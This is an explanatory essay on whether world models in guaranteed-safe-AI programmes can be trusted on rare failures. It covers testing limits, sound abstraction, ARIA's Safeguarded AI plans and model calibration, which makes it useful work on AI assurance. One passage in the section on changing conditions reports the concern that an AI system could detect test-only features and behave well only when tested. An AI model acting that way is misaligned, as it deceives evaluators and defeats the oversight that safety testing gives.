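# Can a world model be trusted on rare failures because its physics and parts are well tested?

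## Why can rare failures not simply be counted?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill people or do damage on a large scale, such as a flight-control computer or the equipment that keeps a national electricity grid in balance. Engineers have two broad ways to estimate how often such a system will fail. In a failure count, they run the whole system, record how many failures occur, if any, and estimate the rate from that record. Alternatively, they can describe the system's surroundings mathematically and calculate what would happen in them.

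Several research programmes in AI safety rely on the second way, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) groups them under the name "guaranteed safe AI". An imaginary AI controller for an electricity grid can illustrate the three-part architecture these programmes share. Once a minute, the controller reads the power flows on the lines, the frequency of the alternating current and the demand forecast, then sets the output of the power stations.

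The first part, the world model, is a mathematical description of how the environment responds to a system's actions. For the grid, it consists of equations for how power reroutes when a line drops out, how quickly generators slow down when demand exceeds supply, and how hot a line gets under a given load and weather. A safety specification defines, in the model's terms, which outcomes are acceptable, such as no line carrying more than its rated load and the frequency staying within half a hertz of normal. The verifier is a program that either proves the controller meets the specification in the world model or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it does not. The controller can be an opaque neural network, because the proof concerns only its effects.

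(Engineers also use the word "model" for something inside the controller. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, mean by it mainly the description of its surroundings from which a system calculates its own next action. The world model of the three-part architecture belongs to the people who check the controller.)

Verification means proving or calculating that a system meets its specification, given the model. Validation means gathering evidence that the model matches the real world well enough for its intended use. For example, a grid engineer validates the model by comparing the dip in frequency it predicts after the loss of a power station with the dip that instruments recorded. If power lines cool faster in the model than in reality, even a flawless proof about the model won't protect the grid on a hot afternoon. Verification and validation take a lot of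 work, which makes sense only if the simpler method of running the controller and counting failures is not enough.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the controller passes n trials without a failure, and suppose it has the same unknown probability p of failing in each trial, independently of the others. The probability of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p makes such a run unlikely, and by the usual convention statisticians rule out every p that would give the run a probability below 5%. The largest p that remains solves

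(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is about three in a thousand. Similarly, after T hours without a failure, the upper limit is about 3/T failures per hour. The 95% is a property of the procedure. A controller whose failure rate was exactly at the limit would still pass the test one time in twenty.

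Some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft must fail less than once in a billion hours. Setting 3/T equal to one in a billion gives T = 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years of testing on one unit. Testing ten thousand units at once would still take 34 years without a failure, and a single failure would raise the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and lengthen the test proportionally. Requirements too strict for any feasible test to confirm are called ultra-reliability requirements. Even a much milder target is impractical to confirm by testing for the grid controller. To show that it causes no more than one blackout a century, its operators would need 300 years without one, because a country has only one grid to test it on.

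Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA engineers, worked through the problem for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They treated a program as a black box that receives a stream of inputs and fails on each with a constant probability. If the probability changes over time, they point out, the estimate needs even more testing. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, or an average of one failure every ten billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take 1.14 million years on average with a single copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure is also a poor basis for a decision. In their worked example, a test that seldom rejects a good system or accepts a bad one must run until the third failure, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

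Butler and Finelli then ruled out two apparent shortcuts. One is to find and fix bugs, plot the falling failure rate and extend the line. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the flight target requires that probability to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. Even if the trend continued that far, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years of testing.

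The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, a given pair will fail together only about once in ten billion hours, and some pair will about once in three billion. But testing cannot confirm independence at such low rates. Suppose some pair actually fails together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would most likely turn up no joint failures, and engineers who took this as proof of independence would overestimate the system's safety by a factor of about three hundred. A team might still write ultra-reliable software, but it would have no statistical means of knowing that it had.

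The aviation requirement also prompted Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, whose title uses "validation" more widely, for the whole business of showing that a finished system is dependable. They assumed that failures arrive at random at a constant rate, and asked how far a clean record should move an assessor who starts out with some belief about that rate. For an assessor with no strong opinion (technically, one who spreads belief evenly over all possible rates), the probability of a further t hours without failure, after t₀ clean hours, is

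t₀ / (t₀ + t).

So after a thousand hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another thousand without one, and about a one in a thousand chance of running another million. Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an assessor would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after the same thousand hours, that the system has an even chance of running for a million. In one of their examples, the assessor must start with a probability of 0.458, which the test raises to 0.5, so nearly all of the confidence was there before the test began.

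Littlewood and Strigini also considered other kinds of evidence, such as the developers' methods and the record of earlier products. They judged that combining these with testing supports somewhat stronger claims, but not claims of ultra-high dependability. They did not expect better mathematics to help, because the problem is "the paucity of evidence". Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, later explained that the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its developers have the resources to collect. They denied having set a fixed limit for all systems, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, although their conclusion is sometimes remembered that way.

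In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to go without a death to show that they are no worse than the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Assuming a fixed probability of failure per mile, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles for 95% confidence, which is 3 divided by the death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. This is the lowest possible figure, because it assumes that no one dies during the test. Real cars will sometimes crash, and estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

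Counting failures works when they are common. There are 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles without an injury would be enough to check a fleet against that rate. Cars in general use could also cover hundreds of millions of miles. But passengers and other road users would bear the risk while that evidence was being gathered, and Kalra and Paddock asked what developers could show before release.

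### When the system or its surroundings change

Every figure so far depends on p staying the same, but developers change their systems all the time. If the grid company retrains its controller after a year without failures, that year is a record of the old version. Engineers would like to apply the record to the new version too, arguing that the changes are small and can only help. This is often reasonable for simple machines, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted it for complex ones. Strengthening one part of a mechanical structure can shift the strain to another part that wasn't designed to take it, and in some large programs fixes eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

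Operating conditions change too. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without the test driver stepping in. Its failure rate is probably below about one in a million miles, but only under the same operating conditions. Human drivers may start to behave more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. A grid's operating conditions change as solar farms replace coal plants and households install batteries. The controller also causes changes, since power companies and large customers adjust to how it behaves.

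Dalrymple and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI system could detect features found only in tests and behave well when they are present. The older papers on flight software had no reason to consider this. The system's failure probability would then differ between test and use, even if the two looked identical to the engineers, and no number of tests without a failure would reveal the difference.

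### Faster tests and the simulator

Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could speed up the count. The time a test takes depends on how often the system receives inputs in service and how long each one takes to try. If a trial takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs the full 1.14 million years to meet their target, one that receives an input every minute needs 1,900 years, and one that receives an input a day needs 16 months. They thought the lower figures were optimistic, because slow systems usually do more computing per input and somebody has to check every answer.

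Computing has become far cheaper since then. The grid controller acts once a minute, so at a tenth of a second per trial, 10,000 processors would get through those 1,900 years in about ten weeks. As Littlewood and Strigini remarked in 2011, the doubt then moves from the length of the test to the test equipment. This consists of the harness, which is the software that feeds in the inputs, and the oracle, which decides whether each output was right. Each action of the controller alters the flows and frequencies that it reads a minute later, so the harness must contain a world model to calculate how the grid responds. The ten weeks of trials therefore count as evidence about the real grid only as far as that model is valid.

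Rare-event sampling saves more time and leads to the same result. Its most common form, importance sampling, deliberately tests dangerous conditions far more often than they occur and then corrects for the difference. Suppose that one minute in a million brings a heatwave together with the loss of two major lines, and that the controller can fail only then. Engineers run 10,000 simulated trials and include this condition in half of them. The controller fails in 50 of those 5,000 trials. Because the condition is 500,000 times more common in the test than in reality, each failure gets a weight of two millionths, and the estimated failure probability is 50 × 0.000002 / 10,000, or one in a hundred million per trial. Plain random sampling would require 300 million trials without a failure to set a limit that low.

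*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the assurance company DNV, describes a recent method based on this idea. A statistical model learns roughly where the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions lies, so that most tests can be run on the risky side. The weighted results then give an upper limit on the failure probability at a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. In trials on an adaptive cruise control and a small drone, the method produced tighter limits than plain sampling. DNV states that the simulator or test rig must reflect the real system well enough and that the assumed frequencies of operating conditions must be right.

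In the grid example, the figure of one failure in a hundred dangerous minutes came from the simulator. If the real controller on the real grid would fail in half of those minutes, the true failure probability is fifty times the estimate, and more simulated trials will only make the wrong number more precise. The weights also don't help with a condition that the simulator cannot produce.

One response is to avoid needing the extreme claim. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which assessors never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms must provide any further reliability. Bishop (2013), in *Does software have to be ultra reliable in safety critical systems?*, likewise argues for giving credit to protection outside the software. Where no such backup exists, or where it might fail along with the system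 it protects, the extreme claim still needs evidence, and failures are too rare to count. Proponents of world models point instead to the physical laws and tested components from which engineers build the model.

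## What exactly do proponents say a world model inherits?

An engineer can calculate the load that would bring a bridge down without waiting for it to fall. She adds up the forces, using what she knows about gravity and the strength of the steel as measured in laboratory tests. Proponents of world models hope to predict the rare failures of AI systems in the same way. Their inheritance argument is that a model's predictions of rare failures get their reliability from the tested laws and components that went into it.

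Dalrymple and colleagues offer bridges as a precedent. They write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theoretical understanding of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Theory wasn't the only cause, since builders also got better steel and learned from the collapses. A rate of 0.4% per decade is about one collapse per 22 million bridge-hours, which can be checked by counting collapses across enough bridges. For ultra-reliable systems, engineers would have to rely on the theory without that check.

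### Six levels of world model

A world model can inherit reliability only if it contains laws or components that someone has tested, and some kinds contain neither. Dalrymple and colleagues sort the options into six levels, according to how much safety each would provide if it worked:

- Level 0: There is no world model. Assumptions about the world are buried in the AI system's training data and design.
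- Level 1: The world model is a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: A machine-learning system generates causal models, which describe what causes what and with what probability. People test it by checking that it gives enough credence to models that scientists have proposed.
- Level 3: The world model consists of one or more causal models that human experts have fully audited.
- Level 4: The world model comes with a formal proof that it is a "sound abstraction" of the fundamental laws of physics.
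- Level 5: There is no world model, because the safety specification has to hold in every possible world.

A level-5 proof might show that the grid controller never sends a power station a command outside the station's permitted range. The proof would hold whatever the grid does, but it wouldn't rule out a blackout.

A level-1 simulator of the grid would be a neural network trained on years of recordings to predict the next instrument readings. It contains no explicit laws and no components that can be tested separately. If none of the recordings includes the loss of two major lines at once, nothing forces the simulated power flows to balance after such an event. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many machine-learning methods tend to be confidently wrong in novel situations. So the inheritance argument can't cover an unconstrained learned simulator, however well it predicts ordinary days.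 If a developer built conservation of energy into the network, its predictions would inherit the reliability of that law, but only about whether the energy balances.

At levels 2 and 3, whether a world model inherits anything depends on what the causal models contain. A causal model that calculates power flows from the laws of circuits has something to inherit, but one that links blackouts to the day of the week with a fitted probability does not, even if experts have audited it.

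The argument fully applies at level 4. Dalrymple and colleagues put models that engineers write by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. This rating seems generous, because few engineering models come with a proof connecting them to fundamental physics. They also expect a single system to mix levels, with strict models of its sensors and weaker ones of social phenomena. A prediction that depends on both parts is only as reliable as the weaker one.

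### What makes an abstraction sound

Every usable model leaves out detail, and soundness is a condition on what it may leave out. Dalrymple and colleagues state this condition in a footnote, in terse mathematical notation.

A complete physical description of a power line would include the temperature of every centimetre. The laws of physics determine how this detailed state will change over the next minute, or at least how probable each change is. The abstract model records only which ten-degree band the hottest point is in, and it has a rule for which bands can follow a minute later. The abstraction is sound if, for every detailed state, any band the hottest point could physically be in a minute later is one that the rule allows from the current band.

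Suppose the hottest point on a line is at 68°C, and the physics takes it to 71°C. The model starts from the band "60 to 70", so it must list "70 to 80" as a possible next band. It must also list "60 to 70", because a line at 61°C starts in the same band and might stay there.

The condition covers a single step, but it can be applied repeatedly, so if every real step has a counterpart in the model, every sequence of real steps does too, however long or unusual. A chain of events that blacks out the real grid once in ten thousand years must therefore exist in the model. If the verifier proves that no sequence in the model ends in a blackout, then no real sequence does either, including those nobody has ever observed.

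However, the condition must hold for every detailed state, and measurements can check only the states they cover, so the rest of the proof has to come from the laws. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that physics is unfinished but see good reason to believe the best current theories are completely accurate in certain domains. Quantum gravity, for instance, appears irrelevant to today's AI systems. Particle accelerators have tested the standard theory of matter at energies of about a hundred billion electronvolts, and a chemical bond involves fewer than ten.

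To make use of this, Dalrymple and colleagues add a requirement to the safety specification: the system must stay within the domains where the theories are known to be accurate. They state it for fundamental physics, where a power grid would easily meet it. But a grid model also contains less fundamental formulas, such as one for how fast wind cools a line, which engineers may have checked only up to 80°C. The same rule would then require a proof that no line ever gets hotter than that, even though the controller can reduce the load on a line but cannot prevent a heatwave.

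### A stack of models

Nobody can calculate how a national grid behaves from its elementary particles, and Dalrymple and colleagues name computational complexity as one of the main obstacles to level 4. They propose combining approximate models in modules, just as science treats fluids as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms.

Steve Omohundro, one of the co-authors, argues that engineers already work like this. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025), he writes that every engineering discipline has developed models that simplify the world enough for people to solve its problems. His example is the semiconductor industry, whose design rules provide strong guarantees that a chip will behave as intended.

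These rules belong to a stack of models in which each layer is justified by the one below. The top layer describes a circuit that handles only zeros and ones. The next layer describes the layout of wires and transistors, and the one below that gives the equations for electric fields and for the materials in the chip. A designer who follows the layout rules can ignore voltages, because specialists have shown that circuits laid out this way behave as the top layer describes. Mechanical engineers similarly have equations for gears, seals and bearings, along with tables of measured values such as the viscosity of a lubricant.

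The equations come partly from physics and partly from experiment, and the more the physics explains, the fewer experiments engineers need. If they know that the heat produced in a wire is proportional to the square of the current, a few measurements can determine the whole curve. Without the law, they would have to measure at every current they cared about. Experiments alone could still give them a statistical guarantee, but only for conditions like those tested. Proponents therefore rely on the physics to extend a model from tested conditions to untested ones.

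How well the stack supports this depends on how each layer was justified. Physicists can say roughly what they leave out at each step from particles to atoms to fluids, and can do a finer calculation if they doubt one. But probably nobody could predict how water freezes under high pressure from particle physics without also using measurements of ice. Engineers often skip the derivation and fit the upper layer directly to data. A grid engineer knows from conservation of energy that any heat that doesn't leave the line must warm it, but she uses a fitted formula to calculate how much heat the wind carries off. Such a formula is a closure model, an approximate relation, fitted to data, that completes equations derived from a reliable law. It inherits nothing from conservation of energy, and is only as reliable as the measurements behind it.

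Ammann, another co-author of the framework, gives an example but does not draw this conclusion from it. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation, and the hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The developers approximated it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. Ammann acknowledges that the springs have no certified limit on their error. The example shows that a fitted approximation can work very well in a game, where a rare mistake only loses a point.

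A layer of the stack can also fail because of the layer beneath it. A program that reads the same memory cells over and over can flip bits in neighbouring cells, which would be impossible if memory behaved exactly as the digital layer describes. Dalrymple and colleagues cite physical attacks of this kind on systems whose software had been formally verified, and conclude that the proofs must extend down to the hardware.

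### Accurate without being exact

The critic Andrew Dickson objects that any guarantee will apply to a severely simplified representation of the world. Ammann agrees that models are never perfect, but replies that they don't have to be. She wants a sound overapproximation: a model that allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more, so that anything the verifier proves safe in the model is safe in reality. Her example is a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be accurate without giving the exact temperature.

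Suppose ten minutes of overload heats a real power line to between 71 and 78°C, depending on the wind. A model that predicts "below 85°C" is sound, while one that predicts "74°C, give or take one" is more precise but wrong on many days. If the line is safe up to 90°C, the verifier can prove it safe with the sound model. If the limit is 80°C, the proof fails even though the real line would stay below it, and the controller has to reduce the load unnecessarily.

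The same approach answers another of Dickson's objections, that a guarantee would need complete data about the world's initial state. The model can begin with a range of wind speeds instead of a single measured one. To account for human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and requiring the verifier to prove safety for every one.

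A model can be sound but too loose to prove anything useful, such as one in which a line may reach any temperature at any moment. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the framework took shape, called the claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible "risible" in a comment under Ammann's reply. He would like to see a demonstration project. Neither side can settle this in general, because how loose a model can be before the proof fails differs from one system to the next.

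Ammann's most ambitious example is a guarantee that a virus can't infect people. She suggests examining every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells, and modeling whether the two could let the virus in. This would take far less computation than simulating a body. It would also reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts for the sake of caution. But even if every calculation were right, the guarantee could be wrong if viruses can enter cells without such a pairing.

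To address the same danger, Omohundro would instead have a biosafety board list the permitted DNA sequences, and would then prove that a synthesis machine can't make any others. This requires a model of the machine rather than a model of human biology, and engineers designed the machine and can redesign it to make the proof easier. The board would still be responsible for judging whether the listed sequences are harmless, because the proof doesn't cover that.

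Ammann also says the approach suits domains that scientists understand well and that are not dominated by chaos, where tiny initial differences soon grow large. She considers it less suitable where the outcome depends on the choices of individual people, unless these average out in a large group. The electricity demand of a million households is fairly predictable, for example, but whether one operator will disconnect the wrong line is not. A sound model has to allow for that mistake, and might then allow too many outcomes to prove the grid safe. Ammann rules out chatbots, because natural language is too open, and also rules out AI systems that could discover and exploit new physical principles. She considers electricity grids, supply chains and research processes good candidates.

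Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but about near-future AI in general when they argue that it is needed. Ammann answers that the benefits of many narrow applications would add up, especially if they made power, water and computer networks harder to attack. This is a reason to fund the work, but it doesn't extend the inheritance argument to the domains Ammann excludes.

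### The argument in five premises

None of these texts contains the whole argument. Reconstructed from what their authors say and what they need to assume, it has five premises:

1. The physical laws in the model hold in every condition that the system and its surroundings can get into.
2. The model of each component matches the real component, within known limits, in all those conditions.
3. Joining accurate models of the components produces an accurate model of the whole.
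4. The model leaves out nothing that could cause the failure in question.
5. The modellers know the inputs, such as the starting state, the properties of the materials, and how often outside events strike or how severe they can be.

If all five are true, the model's prediction of a failure nobody has seen is as trustworthy as the laws and components it is based on. If the model uses sound overapproximation, "accurate" can mean "allows everything that really happens", and "know" can mean "know the range of".

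Ordinary data are most useful for testing physical laws. Every generator that runs as expected adds to the evidence for conservation of energy, which also holds during a blackout. Data on components can be nearly as useful, and they are easier to collect than data on system failures. A laboratory can repeatedly overheat a length of power line until it sags, but nobody can black out a country as an experiment. A component's validated domain, the range of conditions over which its model has been compared with measurements, can therefore extend well beyond normal operation. Extending it that far requires such tests, and records of normal operation can't replace them.

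The evidence that accurate parts make an accurate whole is more limited. Grid records show whether the joined models predict the flows on ordinary days, so they test the interactions that occur on those days. The mathematics of joining models was also unfinished. The first director of the guaranteed safe AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, set out its plan in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024). An appendix lists open questions from the programme's first workshop, including whether safety proofs for the parts of a system can be combined into a proof for the whole, and how to build proofs out of approximations with certified limits on their error.

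Dalrymple and colleagues include completeness in their definition of guaranteed safe AI, meaning that the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the safety specification. Ordinary data can refute the claim that a model is complete but can't confirm it. If a protective switch misbehaves only when the grid's frequency falls below 48 hertz, a model that omits this fault will still match every record from days when the frequency stayed near 50.

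Proponents also reply to the worry that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system could be seriously dangerous only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that in that case the world must be predictable enough to model adequately. However, a system can choose a plan that avoids whatever it can't predict, while a safety model has to cover every plan the system might choose. Building the safety model could therefore be much harder than making a plan.

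Only some of the inputs can be measured precisely. Engineers can measure the resistance of a line to many decimal places, but they have to estimate the frequency of a rare event by counting how often it has happened. If fifty years of weather records contain no example of a certain heatwave and storm together, they rule out only chances above about 6% a year. The verifier can avoid using the frequency by assuming that the combination might occur at any time. It may then prove that the grid would survive, but if the grid would fail, nobody can calculate how often without knowing the frequency.

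### From power grids to cybersecurity

In Dalrymple's 2024 thesis, the programme was to end with a demonstration in at least one narrow domain where full use would be worth billions of pounds. Balancing an electricity grid was one candidate. The world models were to be the "root of trust", meaning that certifying everything else would depend on them. AI assistants would help draft them from scientific papers, spreadsheets, engineering drawings and measurements, and teams of people would audit them.

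Dalrymple planned several checks on the models besides the audit. Bayesian methods would update the models using measurements from the working system, shifting belief towards those that predicted the data best. During operation, software would check whether new data still agreed with the models. He also wanted applications in which the science was settled, detailed measurements were possible and people already had some way of making predictions, so that the new models could be compared with the old. These checks are sensible for ordinary use, but a model could pass them all and still be wrong about a rare failure, because the measurements and the comparison would come overwhelmingly from ordinary conditions. Only the human auditors could notice a missing mechanism that had never shown itself, and only if one of them thought of it.

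The programme has since changed direction. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) published an interview describing a wider toolkit for mathematical assurance, replacing a narrow focus on controlling physical systems. Ammann, now programme director, published version 2.0 of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. She explains that AI had advanced faster than expected and that international agreement on checking AI systems in this way had become less likely. The programme cancelled its machine-learning area and moved £18 million from it into tools that let AI systems write formal models and proofs and let people check them.

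The first applications are now in cybersecurity. Ammann intends to move on to code verified together with the hardware it runs on, and then to physical systems in energy, transport and medicine, as the tools mature. Some work outside software has already begun. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, a team has interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. For climate science, epidemiology and similar fields, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. This would presumably mean showing that the parts of a model agree with one another, which is less than the inheritance argument requires.

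Human review of the models matters even more in the new version. Ammann writes that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". She wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. The plan still includes checks on incoming data during operation.

There is good evidence that verification works for software. Ammann cites a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter. But a program's behaviour follows mostly from rules that people wrote, so success in cybersecurity would be weak evidence that tested physical laws make a model reliable about rare physical failures. Dickson makes a similar point about the Perseverance mission to Mars, where engineers had guarantees that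 the lander's software would run correctly, but not that the spacecraft would land safely.

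## How can ordinary data support a prediction about something never observed?

When the air is at 10°C, a power line carrying 400 amperes settles at 20°C. Engineers want to know how hot it would get at 1,000 amperes, a current it has never carried. They can estimate this by combining the measured temperature with physical laws. A current heats a wire at a rate proportional to the square of the current, and by conservation of energy, a line at a steady temperature loses heat as fast as it gains it. If the heat loss is proportional to the temperature difference between the line and the air, then 2.5 times the current produces 6.25 times the difference. The line should settle 62.5 degrees above the air temperature, at 72.5°C.

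This inference is sound only if the same relation governs both currents. Conservation of energy does hold at both, but the wire's resistance changes, because the resistance of aluminium rises by about 0.4% per degree. A hotter wire therefore produces more heat, which makes it hotter still. The temperature difference r now has to satisfy

r = 62.5 × [1 + 0.004 × (r − 10)],

which gives r = 80, so the line reaches 90°C. Engineers who had checked the simpler model at 200 amperes would have had no warning, because there the correction is less than a tenth of a degree.

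The engineers can still discover the effect without overloading the line. They heat a short piece of the wire to 90°C in an oven and measure its resistance with a tiny current, a test that is cheap and repeatable. They also have to test, in a similar way, whether heat loss stays proportional to the temperature difference up to 80 degrees. They can then use conservation of energy to extend the results to a current nobody has tried, which is how the inheritance argument works when it succeeds.

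### Reliable laws and weaker closures

Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014), in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, put this reasoning into a general form. They consider models of physical systems that people use to predict something they can't measure before they have to make a decision. Such a model starts from a theory that nobody doubts in the situation at hand:

R(u, τ; r) = 0.

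For the power line, R is the balance between heat gained and heat lost, u is the line's temperature, and r stands for the conditions, such as the current and the weather. The remaining symbol, τ, stands for whatever the theory needs but doesn't supply, in this case the resistance of the wire and the rate at which air cools it. A closure model fills the gap:

τ ≈ τₘ(u; s, θ).

Here θ stands for numbers fitted to data, and s for the conditions that matter to the closure itself.

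Because r and s can differ, a model can make predictions about new conditions while using its closures only within their tested range. Oliver and colleagues give the example of a building whose design and loads may be new. The formula for the stress in its steel involves only local quantities, such as the temperature and the strain (how far the steel has stretched in proportion to its length). If the calculated strains all lie within the range that laboratories have tested, the engineers are extrapolating for the building but not for the steel. The rule is never to use a closure outside its calibrated and tested range. Engineers can check this once they have the solution, although for some closures nobody yet knows which variables define the range.

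When a building collapses, its steel stretches far beyond the strains of ordinary use. Laboratories can test steel over that range by pulling samples until they break, but it is harder to test closures for turbulent air or crowds of electricity customers under the extreme conditions of a failure.

A closure can give wrong predictions even when it is used within its range. Suppose engineers fit a cooling formula in a wind tunnel, where the air flows smoothly, but gusts change how well the wind cools a real line. They then test the whole model outdoors on lightly loaded lines. These lines stay close to the temperature of the air however well the wind cools them, so the model passes, although its formula would be wrong for a heavily loaded line. To guard against this, Oliver and colleagues want engineers to identify the closures the prediction is most sensitive to, and then check that some test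 in similar conditions was sensitive to the same ones. If no such test exists, they would trust the prediction only if there were independent reasons to trust the closure.

They also describe how the evidence usually forms what engineers call a validation pyramid. At the bottom are many cheap, well-controlled experiments that each test one closure, like the wire in the oven. Higher up, experiments combine more closures, cost more, and yield fewer and less precise data. At the top are tests of the complete system, which offer the best chance of noticing a phenomenon that no one thought to model. The abundant data behind the inheritance argument are therefore mostly at the bottom.

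### Why more data can make things worse

People usually set the numbers in a closure by adjusting them until the model's output matches measurements. This is called calibration, and it has a trap in it when the model has the wrong form. The standard way to describe the problem comes from the statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001). They write each measurement as a sum:

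measurement = model(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise.

The term δ(x) is the model discrepancy, the difference between reality and the model's output that remains when the parameters θ have their best values. For a parameter with a physical meaning, the best value is the true one. If an engineer leaves δ out, calibration compensates for the discrepancy by moving θ away from the truth.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) studied this with an imaginary "simple machine" that turns effort into work. In the model, work is proportional to effort, y = βx, and the true value of β is 0.65. In reality, friction wastes a growing share of the effort, and the work done is 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x). The difference is so small that it takes a lot of data to detect the curve. The table gives estimates of β from O'Hagan's lecture slides, *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (2016), when the calibration doesn't allow for any discrepancy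 between the model and reality. Standard deviations follow the ± sign.

| Number of measurements | β from efforts between 0.1 and 4 | β from efforts between 2 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 31 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.529 ± 0.011 |
| 91 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0.529 |

With 11 measurements in the lower range, the true value is three standard deviations from the estimate. With 91, it is between six and seven standard deviations away, because the estimate has hardly moved while its stated uncertainty has shrunk. As O'Hagan puts it, "we become more sure of these wrong values". The fitted line is still almost exactly right at an effort of 3, in the middle of the data, but at an effort of 20 it predicts 11.3 units of work and the real machine does 6.5.

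O'Hagan's other example is closer to the problem of predicting an extreme. An object in a hot liquid warms up, then cools as the liquid does, and the model's formula for the cooling is slightly wrong. When calibrated on 91 readings from the early warming phase, the model predicts a peak of 19.4 with a standard deviation of 1.6. The real peak is 12.2 and comes in less than half the predicted time. Readings that cover the peak bring the prediction to 11.9, but by then the peak has already been observed.

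The obvious remedy is to include δ again. Statisticians commonly represent it by a Gaussian process, a flexible random curve fitted to the data. For the simple machine, this gives accurate predictions between the measured points, and more data improves them. But the estimate of β becomes much less certain and still misses the true value. Beyond the measured range there are no data to fit the curve to, so predictions far from the data revert to those of the calibrated model.

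More measurements can't fix this, because a change in δ can offset a change in β. With β at 0.65, a discrepancy that becomes steadily more negative reproduces the real machine perfectly. With β at 0.565, a discrepancy that is positive up to an effort of about 3 and negative afterwards reproduces it just as well. Even unlimited data at efforts between 0 and 4 would not show which is right, and the choice affects what an engineer expects at an effort of 20.

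Knowledge about the machine did help. Friction causes no loss at zero effort and more as effort grows, so Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan required the discrepancy δ to start at zero and then slope downwards. They recovered the true value of β only when they used realistic constraints of this kind. To extrapolate, one would also need to know how δ behaves outside the range of the data, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging". For the inheritance argument, this means that a well-calibrated parameter with a narrow error bar may still have the wrong value. Measuring a physical parameter directly, like the resistance of the wire in the oven, is safer than inferring it from the behaviour of a whole system whose model may be wrong.

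### Putting the error where it arises

Oliver and colleagues object to adding the discrepancy to a model's output. If engineers measure the position of a moving weight but want to predict its top speed, they can't tell from a correction fitted to the positions how to correct the speed. Oliver and colleagues propose putting the uncertainty inside the closure, where the error arises. The reliable theory then carries that uncertainty through to every quantity the model can calculate, measured or not.

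Oliver and colleagues tried this on a simulated weight attached to a spring and a damper, a device that slows the motion by forcing fluid through a gap. Newton's second law is the reliable theory. The closures are the usual simple ones, a spring force proportional to the stretch and a damping force proportional to the speed. In the simulated "reality", the damper heats up as it works, which thins its fluid, but the imaginary modeller doesn't know this. The modeller has a series of position readings for a weight of 1 unit and another for a weight of 2, and has to predict the top speed of a weight of 5. They worked through three versions that differ in what the modeller knows.

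In one version, the modeller believes the closures are right and calibrates only the two constants. At several moments, the measured position was about a one-in-a-million outcome according to the calibrated model, even though the fit looked good to the eye and the model had been calibrated on the same data. The errors were small in absolute terms, but Oliver and colleagues still rejected the model for extrapolation because it gave no indication of how large the errors would be for a heavier weight.

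In another version, the modeller knows the damping formula is faulty but doesn't know why. Oliver and colleagues conclude that no amount of statistical work then allows a confident extrapolation. An error that nobody can explain might grow or shrink under new conditions.

In the last version, the modeller notices that the damper gets warm. A heavier weight loses energy more slowly, so the fluid's temperature should vary less, and so should the damping. If this is right, the uncertainty fitted to the light weight will be larger than necessary for a heavy one, and the prediction will be conservative. The modeller can test this by recalibrating with the weight of 2. The spread in the damping needed to match the data fell by 44%, as expected, and the prediction for the weight of 5 was consistent with the true top speed.

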